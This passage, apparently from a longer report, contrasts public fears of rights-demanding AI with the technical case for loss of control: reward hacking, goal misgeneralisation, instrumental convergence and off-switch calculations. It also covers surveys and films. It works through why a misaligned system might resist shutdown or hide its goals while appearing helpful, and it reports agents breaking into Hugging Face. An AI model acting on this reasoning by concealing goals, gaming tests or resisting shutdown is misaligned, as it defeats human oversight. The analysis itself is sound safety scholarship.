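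The four chains are about 4% of the 106, and none of them depends on an AI wanting equality. Truong and colleagues list 32 kinds of pessimistic argument, and none of their summaries mentions an AI that demands rights or resents how people treat it. In one group of five chains, four speakers explicitly argue that a dangerous AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind.

Some optimistic guests brought up the rebellion story to reject it. Two said that a century of fiction about robot takeovers had taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. Five speakers argued that AI lacks the drive to dominate because it comes from human design rather than evolution. Eight more said that the danger comes from what humans do with AI, a view most Americans shared in a Quinnipiac poll.

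These results show which arguments articulate people make when an interviewer gives them several hours. Guests who talk about AI for a living have reason to avoid scenarios that sound like science fiction films, so talk of an AI uprising may be more common in ordinary conversation than on the podcast. The language models could also have missed a guest's passing remark about rights. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later grouping.

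### What people think of rights for AI

The fullest evidence on rights comes from the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, which asks Americans how they regard AI, particularly AI that can feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a total of 3,500 participants surveyed in late 2021, before Lemoine's claims about LaMDA made the news, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

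The share of respondents who agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" hardly changed between 2021 (37.2%) and 2023 (38%), though people became more likely to see minds in AI, more concerned for its welfare and more threatened by it. By 2023, one in five Americans believed that some AI systems were already sentient. In both years, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

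In the same year, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. The 38% who supported rights and the 69% who supported a ban on sentient AI add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 7% supported both. A person can hope that nobody ever builds a machine that suffers, but want it to have some protection if somebody does. Similarly, someone can want a ban on breeding dogs with painful deformities and still want the law to protect the ones already born.

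We also can't infer what people fear from their support for a ban. Some may want to prevent machines from suffering or to protect humans from machines. Others may never have thought about machine suffering and simply see no need for machines that can feel.

Support for rights looks much lower in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), which Noble Predictive Insights ran for the news outlet in early June 2026 with 2,585 respondents. Among registered voters, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, 11% said that advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were unsure. Support for eligibility was 11% among both Republicans and Democrats, 21% among people under 30, and 24% among Black respondents.

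The figures of 38% and 11%, from surveys three years apart, don't show that support fell. The surveys asked such different questions that one person could be in the majority in one and the minority in the other without changing their mind. A voter could think, for example, that today's chatbots feel nothing, that a machine able to suffer would deserve some legal protection, and that companies shouldn't build one. She would agree with the AIMS statement about rights and support the AIMS ban on sentient AI. She would probably also tell the Center Square's pollsters that "advanced" AI should remain a tool.

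The most important difference is that respondents to the AIMS statement are told to assume the AI is sentient, which for many people settles the hardest part of the question. The Center Square's question, as the outlet describes it, mentions advanced AI but doesn't say whether it can feel, and an advanced system that can't feel may have no use for rights.

The answer options also affect the results. People could agree with the AIMS statement without giving anything up, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown. The Center Square made its respondents choose between rights and human control, which gave no option to someone who wants both, such as a person who would outlaw cruelty to a machine but let its owner switch it off. It also paired rights with personhood, which sounds like a bigger step. Finally, AIMS sampled American adults, while the Center Square reports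 figures for registered voters.

We can't tell how much of the 27-point gap comes from each difference without a survey that gives both wordings to similar people at the same time. Opposition to AI rights may also have grown between 2023 and 2026, as people became more worried about AI. The safest reading is that many Americans would consider some rights for a machine they knew could suffer, but few want to promise rights to advanced AI in general.

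People's views also depend on which rights are proposed. Anthis and colleagues describe a study by Lima and colleagues that showed people 11 possible rights for AI. Participants tended to oppose most of them, including freedom of speech and the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment. They became more supportive after reading that the law already gives rights and duties to some nonhumans. People seem more willing to protect a machine than to give it rights to act for itself, which are the rights the AI usually wants in the rebellion story. This preference fits the finding that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening.

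Only one of the studies that Anthis and colleagues describe has a machine asking for rights. Spence and colleagues showed 167 undergraduates a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. 46% said they would sign, and it made no difference who asked. If a machine's demand were frightening in itself, we might expect the robot to have collected fewer signatures. But this was a mild test, because the request was polite and the students could refuse without consequences. The study also mainly measured whether they would sign, so some could have felt uneasy and agreed anyway.

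### How soon people expect AI to have experiences

The rebellion story depends on an AI having experiences, so it also matters whether people expect such an AI to exist. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

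The two groups gave similar answers, and both took the possibility of machine experience seriously. The median member of the public put the chance at 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while the median researcher said 1%, 25% and 70%. The public was slightly more inclined to think that machines with experience already existed or would arrive soon, but also more inclined to think they would never exist (25% against 10%).

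A median of 5% for 2024 is compatible with the AIMS finding that one in five people believed some AI was already sentient, because a median doesn't show how many people gave much higher answers. The forecasts are harder to reconcile. AIMS respondents expected sentient AI in about five years, while the median respondent in the later survey thought it probably wouldn't exist within ten. The wording of the questions probably explains some of this difference. People asked when sentient AI will arrive may assume it will, whereas people asked how likely it is have more reason to consider that it might not.

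In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Majorities in both groups also wanted such systems to behave ethically and be accountable for their actions.

### The fear that these surveys leave out

None of the results above measures how many people expect AI to demand rights, or how many would be frightened if it did. The Center Square's 77% is the figure most likely to mislead, because someone who thinks of AI as a calculator will oppose rights for it without worrying that it might demand them. Support for AI rights can also reflect fear rather than sympathy, since someone who fears a revolt may hope that granting rights will prevent one, as in the films where peace depends on people recognising the machines.

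Mike Noble, whose firm ran the poll, linked its results to science fiction, saying that many people had watched a lot of science fiction films but that "we're not going to let it run around". His respondents had said only that AI should remain a tool. Some may have been thinking of the Terminator when they answered, and others of the software that handles their insurance claims.

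## The technical argument about misaligned optimisation

Software that handles insurance claims is a better place to start with the technical argument than the Terminator. Suppose an insurer wants such software to settle claims fairly. It can't measure fairness directly, so it scores the software on how many claims it closes without a complaint. The argument begins with the difference between those two things and has five steps:

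1. Developers train a system on a proxy because they can't measure exactly what they want.
2. Some of the options that score highest on the proxy are bad by the developers' own standards.
3. A more capable system can find more options, including bad ones that nobody thought to rule out.
4. Certain intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal.
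5. A system that takes those steps may leave people unable to correct it.

None of the steps involves consciousness or resentment. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Researchers have measured proxy failures in real systems, but the evidence on whether greater capability makes these failures worse is mixed. The fourth step rests mainly on reasoning about idealised agents, and the fifth is a prediction.

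### When the score and the aim separate

The insurer's score (P) is a proxy for the true value, or utility (U), of the software's work. The software always chooses the option with the highest P because nobody has found a way to give it U.

| Option | True value (U) | Proxy (P) |
|---|---|---|
| A: check each claim carefully | 8 | 8 |
| B: check each claim quickly | 6 | 7 |
| C: send letters so confusing that claimants give up | 1 | 10 |

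A weak search that finds only A and B picks A, which is also the best choice for the insurer. A stronger search also finds C and picks it, because C scores 10 and A scores 8. The insurer loses 7 units of true value, and some customers never get money they were owed. The software followed the same rule in both cases, without malice, and the rule did harm only once the search was good enough to find C.

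A stronger search would have benefited everyone if it had found a better way of checking claims, with a U and a P of 9. But choosing the option with the highest P also favours options whose P is high only because the proxy overrates them. Here the proxy overrates C by 9, B by 1 and A not at all. The more options a system can search, the more likely it is that at least one is badly overrated.

The insurer could start counting abandoned claims as complaints, and C would lose its appeal. But this fix works for C because someone noticed the problem, and it doesn't address an option D that nobody has thought of.

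Developers of language models have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they may train a model to predict the next word when they want a helpful and accurate product, and that these aims only partly coincide. It also describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Warmth was therefore a poor proxy for helpfulness, and the tests did not detect the loss of reliability.

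### Bad scores and wrong lessons

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, distinguishes two ways an objective can go wrong. Developers may specify the objective badly, rewarding something slightly different from what they want, as the insurer did. Or they may reward the right thing while the system learns to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Tests before release may miss either problem.

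*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often language models exploit a bad specification. It gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-stage computing tasks, such as processing data. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The instructions didn't mention the shortcuts or any monitoring for them.

The models took shortcuts in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and early training, did so in only 0.6%. R1-Zero may have learned to take shortcuts during its later training, which relied on reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. But the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this. In 72% of the cases, the model's written reasoning included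 an explicit rationale, and models often described the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

It is less clear whether more capable systems do this more often. *EvilGenie* (2025), a similar test for programming, found no significant trend over time, and models that solved more problems generally cheated less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 were exceptions on problems with ambiguous instructions, but only nine problems were of this kind.

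This is a real difficulty for the third step, but it has an explanation. A stronger search can also find better honest options, and a system that can get full marks honestly gains nothing by cheating. Thaman's results fit this explanation. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took more of them on harder versions, where honest solutions were harder to reach. EvilGenie likewise doesn't rule out that cheating moves to harder tasks as models improve, in which case people would see it least on the tasks they understand best.

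Thaman also tried closing the shortcuts. This cut their use by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. Designers can therefore often repair bad specifications, at least when they know where the loopholes are.

An agent can learn the wrong objective even when its score is right, in which case repairing the score wouldn't help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to find an object in a maze. An agent earned a point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. The objects had different colours and shapes, so an agent sent to find a red cross could earn the same reward by learning to look for red things, crosses, or red crosses.

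Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had encountered in training. The agents did not wander at random. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

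Ninety-six of the agents were trained again with a second object, which for some was the same as the first. Features of the first object still attracted them afterwards, even when the second object didn't share those features. A developer who corrects a system by training it on a new goal may therefore leave some of the old goal in place. These were small networks in a toy maze, and large language models may behave differently. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history, so such errors may be foreseeable.

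Testing often can't distinguish a wrongly learned goal from the right one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that people have all labelled correctly. It could learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what a human engineer would say about it. Both behaviours score perfectly in training and give different answers only on code that would fool the engineer, which is when people need the system's help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), virtual mice trained to reach cheese sometimes headed for a corner instead, although they had never been rewarded for reaching the corner itself. This depended on the training method and the mix of mazes they trained in, so more varied training is one possible remedy.

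### Steps that help with almost any goal

The examples so far involve harm only to some policyholders and a mouse. The argument becomes a warning about losing control at its fourth step, instrumental convergence.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) wrote that without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives his reasons. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it can't win any while unplugged. Money would buy chess books and lessons, and nothing in the robot's goal counts against theft or murder. The robot would even resist an engineer who wanted it to play draughts as well, since that would leave less time for chess.

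Ordinary chess programs do none of this, because they search only among chess moves. The argument applies to a system capable enough to consider the plug, the engineer and the bank. Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, also leaves room for prevention, since it defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He considered the logic simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, but in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he recalled people at his lectures standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him.

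The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The intermediate goals he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

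Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different plans all fill in their tax returns, and they do it to avoid trouble rather than to satisfy a craving. On his account, an AI could likewise protect itself because doing so serves its goal, without any urge to survive. A program that can copy itself has little reason to defend any particular machine, provided that some copy survives to pursue the goal. For such a program, Bostrom thought, keeping the goal intact would matter more than survival, whereas LaMDA professed a fear of death.

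A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but any gain would be a reason to continue. This assumes that checking uses up nothing the AI values. Otherwise, even a slight loss from each check would eventually outweigh the shrinking gain in certainty, and the AI would stop.

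### The arithmetic of the off switch

The invoice system ignored a stop order it had already received. A system that plans ahead could also consider a stop order that may never come. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 and an unfinished one is worth 0, there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the system off before it finishes, and preventing this would take time and effort worth 1.

An AI system can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, though some critics have argued otherwise. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of earning a reward of 10 if it allows shutdown, which gives an expected value of 8. If it prevents shutdown, it is certain to earn the 10 but loses 1 in doing so, which leaves 9. A system that chooses the higher expected value will prevent the shutdown, although the calculation assigns no value to its own survival. *The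 Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) answers the critics with a line from co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The preference depends on how likely shutdown is and how much value is lost by preventing it. Below a 10% chance of shutdown, prevention loses more value than it saves. At 5%, for example, allowing shutdown is worth 9.5 and preventing it is worth 9. This is why Melanie Mitchell's coffee-drinker doesn't gather the world's resources to be sure of a cup, since the effort would far outweigh the value of the coffee. But a more capable system might be able to prevent shutdown with less effort. If prevention used up 0.1 of the value instead of 1, the threshold would drop from 10% to 1%.

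The calculation also assumes that the system maximises expected value, that it can reach the switch, and that obeying people earns it nothing. Changing one assumption can change the answer. If half-finished work earned 5, allowing shutdown would be worth 9, the same as preventing it. If attempts at prevention worked only half the time, they would be worth 8, the same as doing nothing. A penalty of more than 1 for interfering with the switch would make allowing shutdown the better option, provided the system couldn't evade the penalty.

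Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped a more basic assumption, that the system knows what its task is worth. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same set-up as a game in which the person knows the action's value and the robot doesn't.

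Suppose finishing the task has an 80% chance of being worth 10 units to the person and a 20% chance of doing her 10 units of harm. In the second column of the table, she can tell whether the task is harmful and presses the switch only if it is. In the last column, she presses it at random. The chance of shutdown is 20% throughout, and preventing shutdown still subtracts 1 from the payoff.

| | Robot certain of the value | Robot uncertain, person knows | Robot uncertain, person presses at random |
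|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Prevent shutdown | 9 | 5 | 5 |

When the person knows better, preventing shutdown means going ahead even when the task is harmful, so its value falls to 5 and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot with this kind of uncertainty never loses by waiting for a rational person's decision. The last column shows that uncertainty isn't enough on its own. If pressing the switch is no evidence of whether the task is harmful, the robot again has reason to prevent shutdown, as it would an accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

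The solution has drawbacks. A robot with too little confidence in its own estimates isn't much use, and the loss of usefulness grows as it has more actions to choose from. If the robot can also learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

A more basic limitation is that the robot in the model already has the right goal and lacks only information about it. A system that had learned the wrong goal, like a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese, would have no use for that information. The off-switch result therefore addresses badly specified objectives better than wrongly learned ones. It is also unclear how developers would build uncertainty about goals into a language model, whose tendencies nobody wrote down.

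### Why a misaligned system might behave well

The same arithmetic can favour good behaviour. Suppose a system has a goal its developers would reject, and it can lower the chance of shutdown from 20% to 5% by being helpful, without losing anything. Being helpful then has an expected value of 9.5, compared with 9 for resisting. If the system announced that it wanted different treatment, and this raised the chance of shutdown to 60%, the expected value would be only 4 unless it also disabled the switch. On these numbers, its best plan is to be helpful and not reveal that it wants different treatment.

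Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but it would stop cooperating if it later expected to calculate more by destroying humanity. Until then, it would have reason not to reveal its goal, because developers who noticed it would presumably try to train it away.

If the technical argument is right, an AI has little reason to begin by demanding rights, as it often does in fiction. In *R.U.R.*, for example, Radius announces his ambition while people can still scrap him. An AI might ask for something if it expected people to agree, which is the hope behind proposals to bargain with AI by offering it rights. It might also reveal its goal through poor planning.

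A system with a reason to hide a goal may still be unable to do so. It would need a lasting goal, some understanding of its own situation and the ability to mislead people over time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of these and similar properties and graded the quality of the evidence.

| Property | Verdict |
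|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |

"Weakly plausible" means that there is some supporting evidence, but it has serious weaknesses. The rating does not measure how probable the danger is. The main weakness is that the experiments were artificial, and none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in everyday use. The evidence on deception was the broadest, with several independent demonstrations, but Uuk and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or imitating patterns under contrived instructions.

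Three of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so their caution is unlikely to come from a wish to play down that risk. They also think influential studies tend to have striking results, which makes their modest verdict more convincing. But the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The systems' age may also explain why the researchers found little evidence of situational awareness, while Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them.

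Uuk and colleagues say that their findings don't disprove the theoretical argument, since the dangers may appear only in more capable systems. That is fair, but if aligned and misaligned systems would both behave well under observation, then good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Researchers can still learn something by testing systems that have no sign of being watched, or by examining how a model produces its outputs, although the latter methods are not yet reliable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

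### What AI researchers make of the argument

Many AI researchers barely know the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level, published a paper in the field or worked in it professionally. Two-thirds of them were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part, and only 87 reached the last part of the survey.

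Only 21% of survey respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the survey's tables.) The alignment problem in general was better known, with 33% having never heard of it or only heard the name.

Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements, including the five below. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

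| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
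| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups nearly agreed about self-preservation but disagreed widely about the off switch, so they may disagree more about whether an AI's resistance would work than about whether it would resist. However, the safety researchers' averages are shaky. They are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven researchers answered.

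The 51% figure doesn't measure how many experts accept instrumental convergence. The full statement was that the drives will "spontaneously emerge", which could describe a survival instinct as easily as a calculation about finishing a task, so someone who believed the rebellion story could also agree with it. Far fewer than half of the respondents knew the concept well, so many of those who agreed must have been thinking of only a rough version of the argument, or a different one.

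People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. In a small test within the survey, each participant read one of four texts, including a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed opinions by much. This doesn't favour Field's explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because reading one short text is much less than knowing the literature.

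When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AIs will develop "their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another named the belief that we can turn AI off if it behaves badly, which 35% of respondents held. Others named the belief that AI will destroy humans, the belief that it can't, and the assumption that the danger comes from a rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society. Some of these experts therefore consider the main danger to be something that others called a misconception. Field published only a selection of answers, so we can't tell how common any of them was.

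### Objections to the assumptions

The argument describes agents that maximise something, but chatbots don't track a score as they talk, and they often contradict themselves. The usual reply is that a system needn't be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous, and that developers are training AI to pursue long tasks without giving up. Brown and Young's agents made fairly consistent choices even though their training didn't require it. However, consistently preferring crosses in a maze is very different from planning to stay switched on, and only evidence from capable systems can show how closely they resemble the agents in the theory.

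*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, examines the theory from four directions. One is moral realism, the view that there are objective truths about right and wrong. If a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover those truths and act on them, Bostrom would be wrong that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. He had already replied that a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever moral understanding requires, or have other desires strong enough to override it. His reply works partly because he defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which seems reasonable when the question is what a machine could do to us. But his thesis is only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, which leaves open how likely developers are to build one when they are trying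 not to.

Häggström also considers that human motivation is messy, since people rarely have one final goal and they let their goals change. The goals of an AI trained on human writing might be just as unsettled, and then it would have less reason to guard any particular goal against correction. That could make the AI easier to control, or it could just make it harder to predict.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Suppose the chess robot has a 99% chance of winning its next match, and robbing a bank to pay for lessons would raise that to 99.1%. If anything that raises the chance of success promotes the goal, then the robbery does, but so do thousands of other actions. Knowing that an action would help therefore doesn't tell us whether the robot would choose it. One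 answer is to compare expected values, as in the off-switch example. But the result then depends on the downsides of each action, which makes it harder to claim that almost any goal leads to the same behaviour.

Bostrom later went further and claimed that the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine whether instrumental convergence supports that claim for a machine whose basic desires are selected at random. The claim requires much more than the fourth step. The machine must also conclude that seizing control is worthwhile, and then succeed against people trying to stop it. Someone could treat the first two steps of the argument as established and give each of the other three a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold, which makes the whole chain about 34% likely. They would then consider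 loss of control less likely than not, even though they thought each step was more likely than not. A one-in-three chance would still be very high for a technology that companies are already selling.

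## Where the film plot and the technical argument overlap

Omohundro's papers and *2001: A Space Odyssey* both feature a computer that resists shutdown because it has a job to finish. Such overlaps make it harder to separate the rebellion story from the technical argument. Critics add that experts who warn about AI are telling stories of their own, and language models learn from all these stories. In July 2026, many journalists compared the actions of OpenAI's agents to a film.

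### Why Skynet attacks

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, the military computer running the American defence network, became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and started a nuclear war. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to pull the plug, and that it then fired missiles at Russia so that Russia would fire back at the United States.

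Neither the film plot nor the technical argument mentions hatred. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer called skluug argues that Skynet kills people because they could switch it off, so its motive is instrumental convergence rather than malice. The post was a reply to people who take the risk seriously but reject the comparison with the film. By skluug's account, some of them got the film wrong while trying to correct the public. The journalist Kelsey Piper had complained about science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and a Vox article had described Skynet as a machine that people built to slaughter other people.

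The film still doesn't fully match the technical argument. In that argument, survival is a means to some other goal, and Skynet has no other goal in either speech. A viewer could suppose that Skynet kept doing its job of finding and destroying threats after it classed its own operators as a threat. It would then resemble the agent that kept running to the coin's old location, because both kept a useful habit in a situation where their designers would not have wanted it. But a viewer could just as easily suppose that Skynet wants to live.

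The operators' panic gives Skynet a reason to resist shutdown on either reading. With the figures from the off-switch example, raising the chance of shutdown from 20% to 95% cuts the value of allowing shutdown from 8 to 0.5, while the value of preventing it stays at 9.

In *The Terminator*, the best-known film about dangerous AI, Skynet revolts but never complains about its treatment or demands rights, and nobody refuses to recognise it as a person. Someone who says they fear a "Terminator scenario" may therefore not be picturing a machine that wants equality.

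The films add a moment of awakening to the technical argument, which can mislead people about what to look for. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at exactly 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. In the technical argument, the danger grows with a system's ability to plan and act, and the system doesn't have to become self-aware first. Some researchers expect AI to become much more capable very quickly once it can improve itself, but that would be a gain in ability rather than the start of self-awareness.

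The films also show the conflict as a long war between roughly equal sides. As skluug points out, there would be no film if humans had no chance. A system far more capable than people would have little need to fight such a war, and one only slightly more capable might do better to hide its aims.

Skynet has a practical reason to build human-shaped machines, because they can get close to people without raising suspicion. But casting Arnold Schwarzenegger as one of them makes the danger look human, when it comes from a computer network. Skynet kills three billion people with missiles before any of its cyborgs appear.

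James Cameron, who directed both films, told an interviewer in 2023 that the biggest danger was a different one, the weaponisation of AI, because people would be unable to de-escalate (Kellman and Bahr, *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Associated Press, 2026).

### HAL's conflicting orders

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) comes closer to the technical argument. HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter and has to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working, and the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL. It follows the conversation by reading their lips, kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back on board. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it tells him.

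The film never explains the false report. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with director Stanley Kubrick, offered an explanation in his novel of the same name. HAL's designers had built it to give accurate information, and officials then ordered it to keep a secret from the people it worked with. The conflict led HAL to make mistakes, which led the crew to consider disconnecting it. Clarke writes that HAL set out, without rancour, to remove the crew.

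An engineer could describe this as a badly specified objective. Nobody told HAL which order mattered more, or made it value the crew's lives above both. Killing the crew would let HAL obey both orders, because nobody would be left to deceive. The officials could have prevented the killings by telling the astronauts the secret, without freeing HAL.

HAL also behaves as a misaligned system would have reason to. It stays polite, conceals its plan until it can act, and makes no demands. It has no body apart from the ship, and the film has no scene in which it wakes up.

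But HAL isn't a pure example either, because the novel and film also give it a second motive, closer to the rebellion story. In the novel, it regards disconnection as death because it has never slept, and in the film it tells Bowman that it is afraid as he shuts it down. The film leaves open whether the fear is real. Earlier, Bowman tells a television interviewer that HAL acts as if it has emotions because its designers wanted it to be easy to talk to. He says he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether it has real feelings, and many people would say much the same about chatbots today.

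### Do experts tell human stories too?

Expert warnings about AI can also include much of the film plot. In Quanta Magazine, Amanda Gefter argues that stories of AI wanting to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models.

Gefter opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in the New York Times. In his version, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it went online to hire a person to solve it. When the person asked if it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Gefter calls the story wildly misleading and points to the transcripts of the test, which record what the researchers did as well as what the model wrote. If the researchers supplied the plan, the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could form one by itself. Even so, the excuse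 was false and a person believed it.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Philip Ball objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, few reporters asked what qualified him to know. Ball thinks critics should dispute this framing rather than the probabilities.

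Ball is right that a job at an AI company doesn't make someone good at predicting human extinction. But the industry can't have invented the argument. Omohundro published his version in 2008, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Wiener and Turing had described the danger decades earlier. AI companies may be the reason the story has become so prominent, and some may exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. That is a reason to examine their claims more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

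Melanie Mitchell objects to the language people use to describe AI. In a September essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), she says that misleading human metaphors have filled the field since it began. "Thinking" and "understanding" are old examples. The latest comes from the hack of Hugging Face, which many people described as rogue agents escaping from their cages and forming a scheming swarm. Mitchell blames the people who failed to make the test safe.

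The usual reply is that researchers can describe and measure goal-directed behaviour without attributing feelings to anything. They can change a system's circumstances and record what it does. If it keeps reaching the same result after they block its usual route, it is useful to describe the system as pursuing that result, and further tests could prove that description wrong. Brown and Young used this kind of description when they predicted which objects their maze agents would seek.

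This answers Mitchell's point about metaphors fairly well, at least for behaviour that researchers have already observed. It is a weaker answer for predictions, because a measured tendency to cheat on tests doesn't show that a future system will take over the world, and a scenario that links the two may depend on many human assumptions. The Los Angeles Times also quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND. He calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about future events. But when he and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, they didn't rule it out.

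### What models learn from the stories

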